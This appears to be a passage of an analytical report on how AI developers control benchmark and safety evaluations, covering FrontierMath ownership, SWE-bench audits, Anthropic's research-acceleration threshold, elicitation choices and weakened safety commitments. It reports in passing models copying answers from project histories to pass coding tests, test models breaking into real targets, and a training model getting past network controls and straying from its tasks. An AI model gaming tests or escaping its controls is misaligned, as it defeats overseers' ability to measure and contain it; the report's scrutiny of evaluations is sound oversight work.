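METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer running the same test could have published only one and cited a sensible rule to justify the choice. Fixing the rule before the test would limit this freedom. METR's usual rule was already in place, but even METR wouldn't rely on the estimate that rule produced.

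METR still concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR gave more weight to OpenAI's own numbers.

### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, announced in November 2024. Keeping the problems private is meant to stop developers from training on them, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch may test any model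 on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its model o3 in December. At the unveiling, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, when other models had solved less than 2%. Epoch announced the partnership then, but didn't explain until later who owned the problems or who could see them. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor had complained online that mathematicians contributing problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

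Epoch was partly responsible for the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access. But Epoch later said that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

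None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the problems it was holding back. Access can also help in less blatant ways. A company that knows which kinds of problem a test contains can look for training material that covers them, or choose the version of a model that handles them best, while its competitors would have to guess. The 50 held-back problems are a good check for memorised solutions but a weaker check for this sort of preparation, because OpenAI can read the questions.

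Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) acknowledged that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. Epoch promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and name the funders before release. These promises didn't undo the FrontierMath contract, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. OpenAI's launch post for Astra advertised a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, and that score warrants the same caution.

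In the 2026 update, Epoch also dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Errors on this scale can distort scores even if nobody has a conflict of interest, and they give a developer a legitimate reason to question an unfavourable result.

### Tests that OpenAI audited and dropped

OpenAI questioned two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and stopped recommending both. In each benchmark, a model has to fix real problems from public software projects, and it passes if its code satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI had helped create one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 by having engineers check 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

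In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, the ones that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests checked for details the instructions never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

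That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. If all of them were impossible, no model could legitimately score above roughly 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the flaws could explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of memorized information about the software.

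OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks, and then audited that test as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

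Some of these flaws made the test too easy. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it failed only about 144. It must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents considered broken, or at least 105 of the engineers' 249. The engineers' most common complaint, that the tests would accept an incomplete fix, applied to about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws. Lucky guesses, memory or copying could explain those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying answers from the projects' records of past changes.

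OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an obvious interest in which benchmarks stay in use. A developer that is behind on a benchmark gains when people stop using it. OpenAI gives the best score on each benchmark but doesn't say whose model achieved it, so its reports alone don't show whether it was abandoning benchmarks on which it was behind. The way it chose the 138 problems also introduced a bias. Looking only at problems that a model fails will uncover tests that reject good answers, but will mostly miss tests that accept bad ones. The second audit covered both kinds of flaw.

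The audits still seem broadly sound. OpenAI described its methods, disclosed memorisation in its own model and twice withdrew support for a test it had promoted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test of that name flawed, and Artificial Analysis reached its decision on SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. These outside findings make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problems.

The choice of replacement tests may matter more. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, including its own GDPval, because models can't easily train on questions that were never public. That's a good remedy for memorisation, but it gives more control to whoever owns the questions. If the owner is a developer, outsiders may be unable to audit the questions as OpenAI audited the public tests.

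### Developers' figures compared with reruns

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro and compared its results with the developers' own. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used a basic harness called Terminus-2 for every model, and also ran OpenAI's models with Codex:

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS with Terminus-2 | CAIS with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
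| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | Not run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | Not run |

OpenAI would appear to have overstated its scores by 7 to 16 points based on the basic harness alone, but the gap shrinks to between 0.3 and 3.7 points with OpenAI's own tool. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 almost exactly matches the rerun, and its figure for Opus 4.6 is 3.3 points lower than the one CAIS obtained.

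The developers' figures are higher than CAIS's in four of the five cases, and the average difference across all five is only 0.8 points, using the Codex results for OpenAI's models and the Terminus-2 results for Anthropic's. Chance could produce gaps of 2 or 3 points on a test of this size. CAIS also blocked ways for models to look up existing fixes online or in the project's history, which would lower its scores relative to any run that left them open. Five comparisons are too few to show whether developers slightly inflate their scores, but these give no sign of large-scale misreporting.

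The gap was much larger for o3 on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced a score of 25% in December 2024, but Epoch got about 10% when it tested the released model the following April (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). The two tests probably used different systems. When OpenAI announced its figure, its research chief, Mark Chen, said it came from internal tests with "aggressive" computing settings. BusinessGhana describes the figure as a likely upper bound from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. The original claim may have been accurate, but customers who took it as a description of the product would have expected too much.

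Developers also present scores for competitors' models in their launch announcements. TNW reports that a Fortune investigation found five figures in OpenAI's Astra post that had been changed after publication. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Two other Anthropic scores went up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which wouldn't explain a drop of nearly ten. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published score.

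Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changed in the same post from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% on its own test, down from 92% for the previous model. The two tests' results could both be correct, since a test with harder questions, or one that counts only the questions a model can't answer, would produce a much higher rate. OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that the system card didn't even give the number of questions. Outsiders can't rerun that test to find out why its rate is lower.

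## Where developers decide in safety tests

Benchmark scores mostly affect how well a model sells, but safety test results can also delay its release. Developers write the rules for such delays in their own safety frameworks. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, a developer's internal team first tests whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

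Anthropic went through these steps before it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. One threshold in its framework concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the company found that the speedup hadn't reached that threshold.

| Step | Who decided | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consider | Anthropic | Anyone who reads the framework |
| Threshold | Anthropic | Anyone can criticise the wording, but only Anthropic can change it |
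| Tests and other evidence | Anthropic, apart from the tasks that outside testers chose | An outsider with the company's internal data |
| Elicitation | Whoever ran each test | A second tester with the same model, tools and time |
| Reading of unclear results | Anthropic | A reviewer who sees all the evidence |
| Sign-off | Anthropic | A reviewer or regulator, if the company shares its reasoning |
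| System card | Anthropic | Outside testers, for the part that describes their work |

### A threshold for faster research

The harm behind this threshold is indirect. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can test them or develop safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore bases the threshold on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to extra computing power or other inputs.

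This definition leaves several choices open, including how long a speed-up must last to count as sustained and which period to use as the baseline. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI began to help, and now gain 19. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast. If the company picks an earlier period in which its models gained 12 points a year, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast.

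METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public estimate of that acceleration. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

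Those two estimates give different answers depending on how one reads the threshold. If overall progress must double and AI need only be a plausible cause, the figure to compare with 2 is 1.9. If AI alone must account for a doubling, the figure is lower:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Cotra's summary supports the first reading. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic referred to an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean either.

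The threshold also applies to the company, whereas a system card describes a model. A laboratory might be making progress twice as fast as before even if its new model is no better at research than the last one.

### The evidence for the September finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives three grounds for the company's conclusion about Opus 5.5. The company said the model was at or slightly above the level of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in AI research, and was far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers. It also said its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling caused by AI.

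Only the last of these directly addresses the pace of progress. An assistant can speed up a laboratory without replacing anyone, and METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people working with AI help. Repeated comparisons with an earlier model can also hide cumulative gains. Anthropic had cleared Claude Opus 5 in July partly because its research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5. If each of five successive models is 4% better than the one before, every comparison looks reassuring, yet the fifth is 22% better than the original model.

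Direct tests of research ability had also become less useful. In *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on the July system card, thezvi complained that models had already reached the top of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, leaving the company to rely on impressions. A test that every recent model passes can't measure the differences between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests of public models that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's reliance on judgement therefore partly reflects a problem that independent evaluators also have.

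The choice of which models to count may have mattered more. METR's estimate included scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae says METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Outsiders could have calculated a trend only from the public models.

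Staff surveys are another possible source of evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

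### The share of research that a model leads

A developer could also track the share of its research that its model leads under human supervision, and have the model rate each project. In a hypothetical case, that share rises from 1% to 25% in six months.

This sounds like a breach of a threshold for doubled progress, but the index measures something else. Suppose research tasks follow one another, the model finishes its 25% instantly, and people do the remaining 75% at their old pace. The whole project then goes only 1.33 times as fast:

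$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.25} \approx 1.33$$

If AI also helps people do their share 1.5 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 2. The same index value could therefore come from a company well short of the threshold or from one that has just reached it. A more useful index would also record how much AI speeds up the work that people lead.

Using a model to rate its own contribution is a problem even if the developer doesn't want to influence the result. The model may overlook mistakes it made in the work, or mistake a confident report for evidence that it led the work. Replacing the rating model with a newer one could also change the index even if the work hasn't changed. The developer could check for these problems by having researchers rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings, and an outside evaluator with access could repeat the test.

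It isn't clear whether a developer would prefer to report a high or a low share. A high share suggests a technical lead, which can help attract investors, but it also raises questions about whether people are still in control.

### How little elicitation can hide a capability

Once a developer has chosen a test, its staff decide how hard to work at drawing out the model's best performance. To see how much this can matter, take an invented threshold of 50 successes on 100 research tasks. On any single attempt, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 30 easy tasks, a 30% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones and no chance with the other 30. Its expected score with one attempt per task is

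$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 40 = 39$$

If the testers allow three attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance rises to 99.9% on an easy task and 65.7% on a harder one:

| Attempts per task | Expected score | Above the threshold of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | No |
| 3 | 56 | Yes |
| 5 | 63 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. Allowing three attempts is fair if a user could tell which one worked, for example by checking whether a new program trains a model faster, but too generous if a wrong answer looks just like a right one. A team can therefore defend whichever score it prefers.

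A developer can allow for weak elicitation by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 50, and testers made only one attempt per task but expect users to gain about 17 points by trying three times, the developer should treat a score of 33 as the warning level. This requires an honest estimate of what the testers missed, which is hard to make when finding more would delay the launch.

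The effect can be large. Two changes to the test software nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games, as described earlier. Outside testers also depend on developers to tell them which techniques work. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR hadn't missed a useful tool or method. Such assurances can be wrong even when developers give them in good faith.

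METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. This was enough time to look for a large jump in ability, but little time to discover everything skilled users might get from the model over several months.

### The burden of proof

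Test results often neither demonstrate a dangerous capability nor rule it out. The framework needs a rule for these cases, and the choice of rule can matter more than the test. A lenient rule lets the developer release a model unless the test shows that the capability is present, while a strict rule requires the developer to show that it is absent before release.

For example, METR's estimate of acceleration has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval extends both below and above 2, Anthropic could truthfully say that such data didn't demonstrate a twofold speed-up, and a critic could truthfully say that they didn't rule one out.

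The September finding was close to the lenient rule, at least in its wording, because Anthropic said its measures didn't show a sustained doubling. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the same system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which doesn't rule out a doubling. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns reviewers to look for developers who treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

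A negative result should be more reassuring when the test is more likely to catch a dangerous model. If 30 of 100 models have a dangerous capability, a test that detects it 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm would catch 12 and miss 18. The 88 models it doesn't flag would all get the same result, no evidence of danger, although about one in five of them is dangerous.

A developer following the lenient rule would release all 88. If the strict rule allowed at most a 5% chance of danger, the developer would have to hold them all back, because the test gives the same result for the 18 dangerous models as for the 70 harmless ones. A stronger test that detected the capability 95% of the time would miss 1 or 2 of the 30 dangerous models. The chance of danger after a negative result would then be about 2%, and both rules would permit release.

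Who bears the burden of proof affects which kind of test a developer wants. If others must show that a model is dangerous, a weak test helps the developer because it finds less. But if the developer must show that the model is safe, a weak test leads to delay, so the same commercial pressure gives the company a reason to build a better one.

In the example with the weak test, however, a strict rule would keep 70 harmless models off the market. No finite set of tests can prove that a model will never do something, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts its evaluations can't find every possible failure before release. A workable rule has to state how much uncertainty is acceptable and what the developer must do when it can't reduce uncertainty to that level, such as adding safeguards while it runs better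 tests.

Anthropic used firmer reasoning for another threshold in the same system card. It concluded that Opus 5.5 couldn't give the most serious help with new biological or chemical weapons, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Such weaknesses are evidence of inability, which is stronger than a failure to find ability. This evidence is only as reliable as the tests that produced it, but a biologist could examine each weakness and argue about whether it would stop an attacker.

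### Sign-off and the published account

Anthropic made the final decision on Opus 5.5 itself. Outsiders can check such a decision without rerunning any tests by reviewing the argument from evidence to conclusion. METR did this for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 risk report that the danger of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR (2026) said in its May review that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

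Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed anyway, because its own tests and the model's record since release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any important field. Part of that record was the lack of public reports that the model had done so in the roughly three months it had been available. This is also an absence of evidence, but a stronger one than a small survey can provide. Anthropic's judgement was apparently right, but its published case for it was poor.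 Readers of the report alone couldn't have known that the judgement was right, and METR published its review long after the release decision.

METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic shared unpublished material with it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey.

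The system card is the last step, where the developer decides how to describe the work of others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. In the card, Anthropic wrote that findings from external testing were consistent with its decision on the research threshold. METR had looked at closely related questions: whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. But METR said it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. "Consistent with" is therefore a fair description, though a hurried reader could mistake it for confirmation of Anthropic's decision. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

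Some of Anthropic's other publications were more reassuring than its internal data. METR compared public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report with other internal evidence and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration of Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

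Anthropic changed its position on the threshold seven weeks after releasing Opus 5.5. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November, part of the company's preparations to sell shares, in which Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that the model didn't meet the threshold but that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the whole company.

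The same could be said of the September finding, and at least one more internal model may have finished training in the meantime. But the July definition already covered expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could have asked in September what it expected from models it was still developing. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, had concluded four days before the filing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. None of this proves that commercial pressure influenced the September decision. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it unusual access and announced the unwelcome result itself, which a company determined to hide its progress would be unlikely to do.

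### Developers' reasons for keeping control

Developers give or could give four main reasons for making these decisions themselves, and the strongest is expertise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is plainly true of scores for unreleased models, but the argument is only about where the data are. METR produced an estimate within 11 weeks of getting the data, although Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible obstacles to further progress changed several times. Knowing how a model works also doesn't make someone good at every kind of measurement, as the mistakes in Anthropic's survey show. Outsiders need the developer's staff to explain the data, but the staff don't have to be the only people who interpret them.

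Security is a good reason for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic cut from the public version of its assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

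The worry about helping rivals is plausible, but a developer could make the same deletions for commercial reasons as for safety reasons, so readers can't tell which reason explains a given deletion. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle to checking evidence than to publishing it. METR saw evidence that the public did not, and a second evaluator could review it under the same restrictions to test whether they reach the same estimate.

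Outside checks also take time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fully repeating a developer's tests requires a lot of time and computing power. For the hypothetical developer that lost $115 million for each week of delay, waiting for an 11-week assessment would cost nearly $1.3 billion, and two weeks of outside testing would cost $230 million. These costs explain why developers resist a full review of every release. Delay is a much weaker objection to checking the research threshold, which concerns the company's pace and not a finished product. An evaluator could track that pace all year and have an answer ready before the next launch. Delay is a stronger objection to long outside tests of the finished model, though the developer can shorten the wait by granting access earlier.

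The developer is legally responsible for what it releases, so it can reasonably insist on making the final decision. An outside tester that could block a launch without sharing the resulting losses might be too cautious. But a developer can make the final decision without controlling the tests, just as directors remain responsible for their company's accounts when an outside auditor checks them.

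Legal responsibility may also encourage candour. American investors can sue over a prospectus that misleads them about something important, and Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. The law may not have prompted the announcement, since METR had published its assessment five days earlier. And because the law protects investors, it may not help people who are harmed by a badly judged release but own no shares.

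## Whether developer control predicts delayed or weaker tests

If the argument is right, tests should be weaker or later where developers control them. Critics often support this with a list of promises that developers broke. Such a list can show that developers sometimes weaken their rules, but not that control over the rules made this more likely, because it leaves out the promises developers kept and the rules that were weakened when others controlled them.

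### What would count as prediction

A proper test would start from a full list of commitments and a written rule for deciding whether someone kept, weakened or broke each one. It would also need a comparison with commitments that developers don't control. Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

| | Launch approaching | No launch approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Developer controls the test | 32 of 80 commitments slip (40%) | 16 of 80 slip (20%) |
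| Someone else controls the test | 16 of 80 slip (20%) | 16 of 80 slip (20%) |

In this example, an approaching launch doubles the rate of slippage only where the developer is in control, which would be good evidence for the argument. If the rate doubled in both rows, the more likely cause would be something that affects everyone, such as the difficulty of testing a new model in time. A study would need roughly 80 commitments in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40%.

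Nobody appears to have published a study of this question, though some research covers parts of it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises to the US government. The six highest scorers, all at 66% or more, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This doesn't fit a simple rule that companies with more at stake behave worse, although the Forum also publishes guidance that helps its members comply.

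The coding rule is also hard to write. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

### How frameworks change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a full list of changes to developers' safety commitments. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, force, disclosure or consequence. Among existing commitments, 306 changed materially, and 230 of those (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

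That figure leaves out 173 new commitments that the same revisions added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only 48% of all material changes. But that count is too favorable to developers, because it treats a new reporting duty as equal to a lost promise to stop training. Zhu also coded changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but removing those cases only lowers the original figure to 70%.

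The changes also aren't independent, since one team usually writes a whole revision. Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened. If each revision were equally likely to lean either way, nine or more would lean towards weakening about 7% of the time. So the pattern is suggestive, but the 306 changes provide much less evidence than 306 independent changes would.

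Nobody coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first coding and the repeat checks. This could have biased the results in Anthropic's favour, but there is no sign that it did. Anthropic weakened 88% of its changed commitments, compared with 67% for the other developers together. Anthropic may have promised more than the others to begin with, which would have left it more to weaken.

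Zhu mainly examined whether developers announce their changes. In their own accounts, developers failed to state 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If a vague mention of the general subject counts as an announcement, the figures fall to 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely, but not to be much more likely to omit them.

Zhu didn't match the revisions to product launches or include a comparison group of rules that developers don't write. These are the larger gaps for the question of prediction. Matching the revisions to launches would be fairly easy, since both sets of dates are public.

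### Commitments and launches in 2025 and 2026

Watchdogs reported many of the known cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several that the Midas Project, a nonprofit, found while tracking company policies. The table adds other lapses, along with cases in which a developer held back to its own disadvantage. The last column gives a less obvious possible explanation for each case, which is innocent for the lapses and self-interested for the acts of restraint.

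| Date | Commitment | Who could change it | Release pending | What happened | Stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | Publish a safety report with each major model | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, already in use | The model card came out about three weeks late | The release was experimental | Google had done the tests and was slow to write them up |
| April 2025 | Test thoroughly before release, with no fixed length | OpenAI | o3 | Press reports described much shorter testing | Automated tests had made the work faster | Unnamed testers may not have been typical |
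| April 2025 | Release nothing above "medium" risk | OpenAI | o3, launched the next day | OpenAI allowed high-risk releases with safeguards | A sharper focus on serious risks | The old limit was too blunt for more capable models |
| May 2025 | Protect model weights against theft, including by insiders | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, about a week away | Anthropic excluded insiders with certain access | This level of security wasn't meant to stop them | Stopping such insiders may not yet be practical |
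| February to August 2025 | Publish a full safety framework by February | xAI | Several Grok models | xAI published a draft on time and a full version six months late | The first version was only a draft | A young company lacked the staff |
| August 2025 | Deploy no model that lies more than half the time on a set test | xAI | Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI released it with a score of 71.9% | The rule didn't cover a coding model | The rule was badly drafted |
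| February 2026 | Add misalignment safeguards at the "High" cyber level | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI released it without all of them | The wording was ambiguous | The wording really was ambiguous |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic | None named | Anthropic limited the pledge to times when it has a clear lead | Rivals would carry on | The pledge was distorting judgement about capabilities |
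| August 2026 | Report a "Critical" cyber capability | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI applied the label | It couldn't rule the capability out | The label also advertised the model |
| August 2026 | Keep safeguards ahead of capabilities | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI paused some training | It needed better monitoring and security | The Hugging Face attack had forced its hand |
| July to August 2026 | Keep test models away from real targets | Anthropic | None named | Anthropic disclosed three break-ins and halted some tests | It needed to fix its test environments | OpenAI's disclosure had made silence riskier |
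| September 2026 | Keep training runs off the internet | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI stopped its top models' training for 11 days | A model had got past its network controls | Another public failure would have been very costly |
| September 2026 | Release only models that meet its safety standards | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release | The model strayed outside its assigned tasks | Customers wouldn't have wanted it either |

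The third column lists the developer in every row, so even with more rows like these, the table couldn't compare developers' rules with anyone else's.

### Where rules gave way

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger thresholds, on 15 April 2025. The Decoder connected the revision with reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had reported that testers were getting days instead of the months they once had. An automated suite can cover in a day what once took a team weeks, so shorter testing isn't necessarily weaker. But automation helps less with finding unexpected problems, which is much of the reason for giving testers months.

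Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder adds that the overall level of risk must not rise. OpenAI disclosed this change, but Zhu found that the company's list of twelve changes omitted another. OpenAI had dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and kept only a clause that let it use outside evaluators at its discretion. The omitted change is more relevant to developer control than the higher risk limit because it loosened a rule about who tests the models.

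Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came three weeks late, is a milder case. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected developers' own evaluation results on matters such as bias and privacy, and found that 13% appeared after the model's release. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive. The delay may therefore have done readers little harm, although people who chose the model during those weeks did so without the report.

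A year later, in February 2026, Google released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material gain in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the update had been running on the new model. That is an inference, and Google may have done adequate tests without publishing them.

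xAI's rule about lying gives the clearest sequence. Its August 2025 framework set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A week later the company released a model well over the limit, and said the limit didn't apply to coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, and Zhu found no published explanation. One score just under the line could easily be chance, and MASK may be a poor measure of danger. Still, a company that had found a better measure would normally put a new number in place of the old one.

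Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under a stricter set of protections. In May 2025, shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements in that set so that they no longer covered theft by insiders who could reach the systems handling the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the revised policy. The timing looks bad because, under the old wording, the company would have had to meet a harder standard, delay the launch or admit that it fell short.

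### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training a new model if the model was at least as capable as one that required stronger security and that security wasn't ready. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, but only while it believes its lead is significant. Anthropic explained this change at length, but Zhu found that the same revision removed other commitments less visibly, such as a duty to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

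The pledge had also been weakening for some time. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause or delay whenever its safeguards fell behind. In October 2024, the company replaced one statement of this commitment with a promise to act promptly and reduce the risk in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account of the revision.

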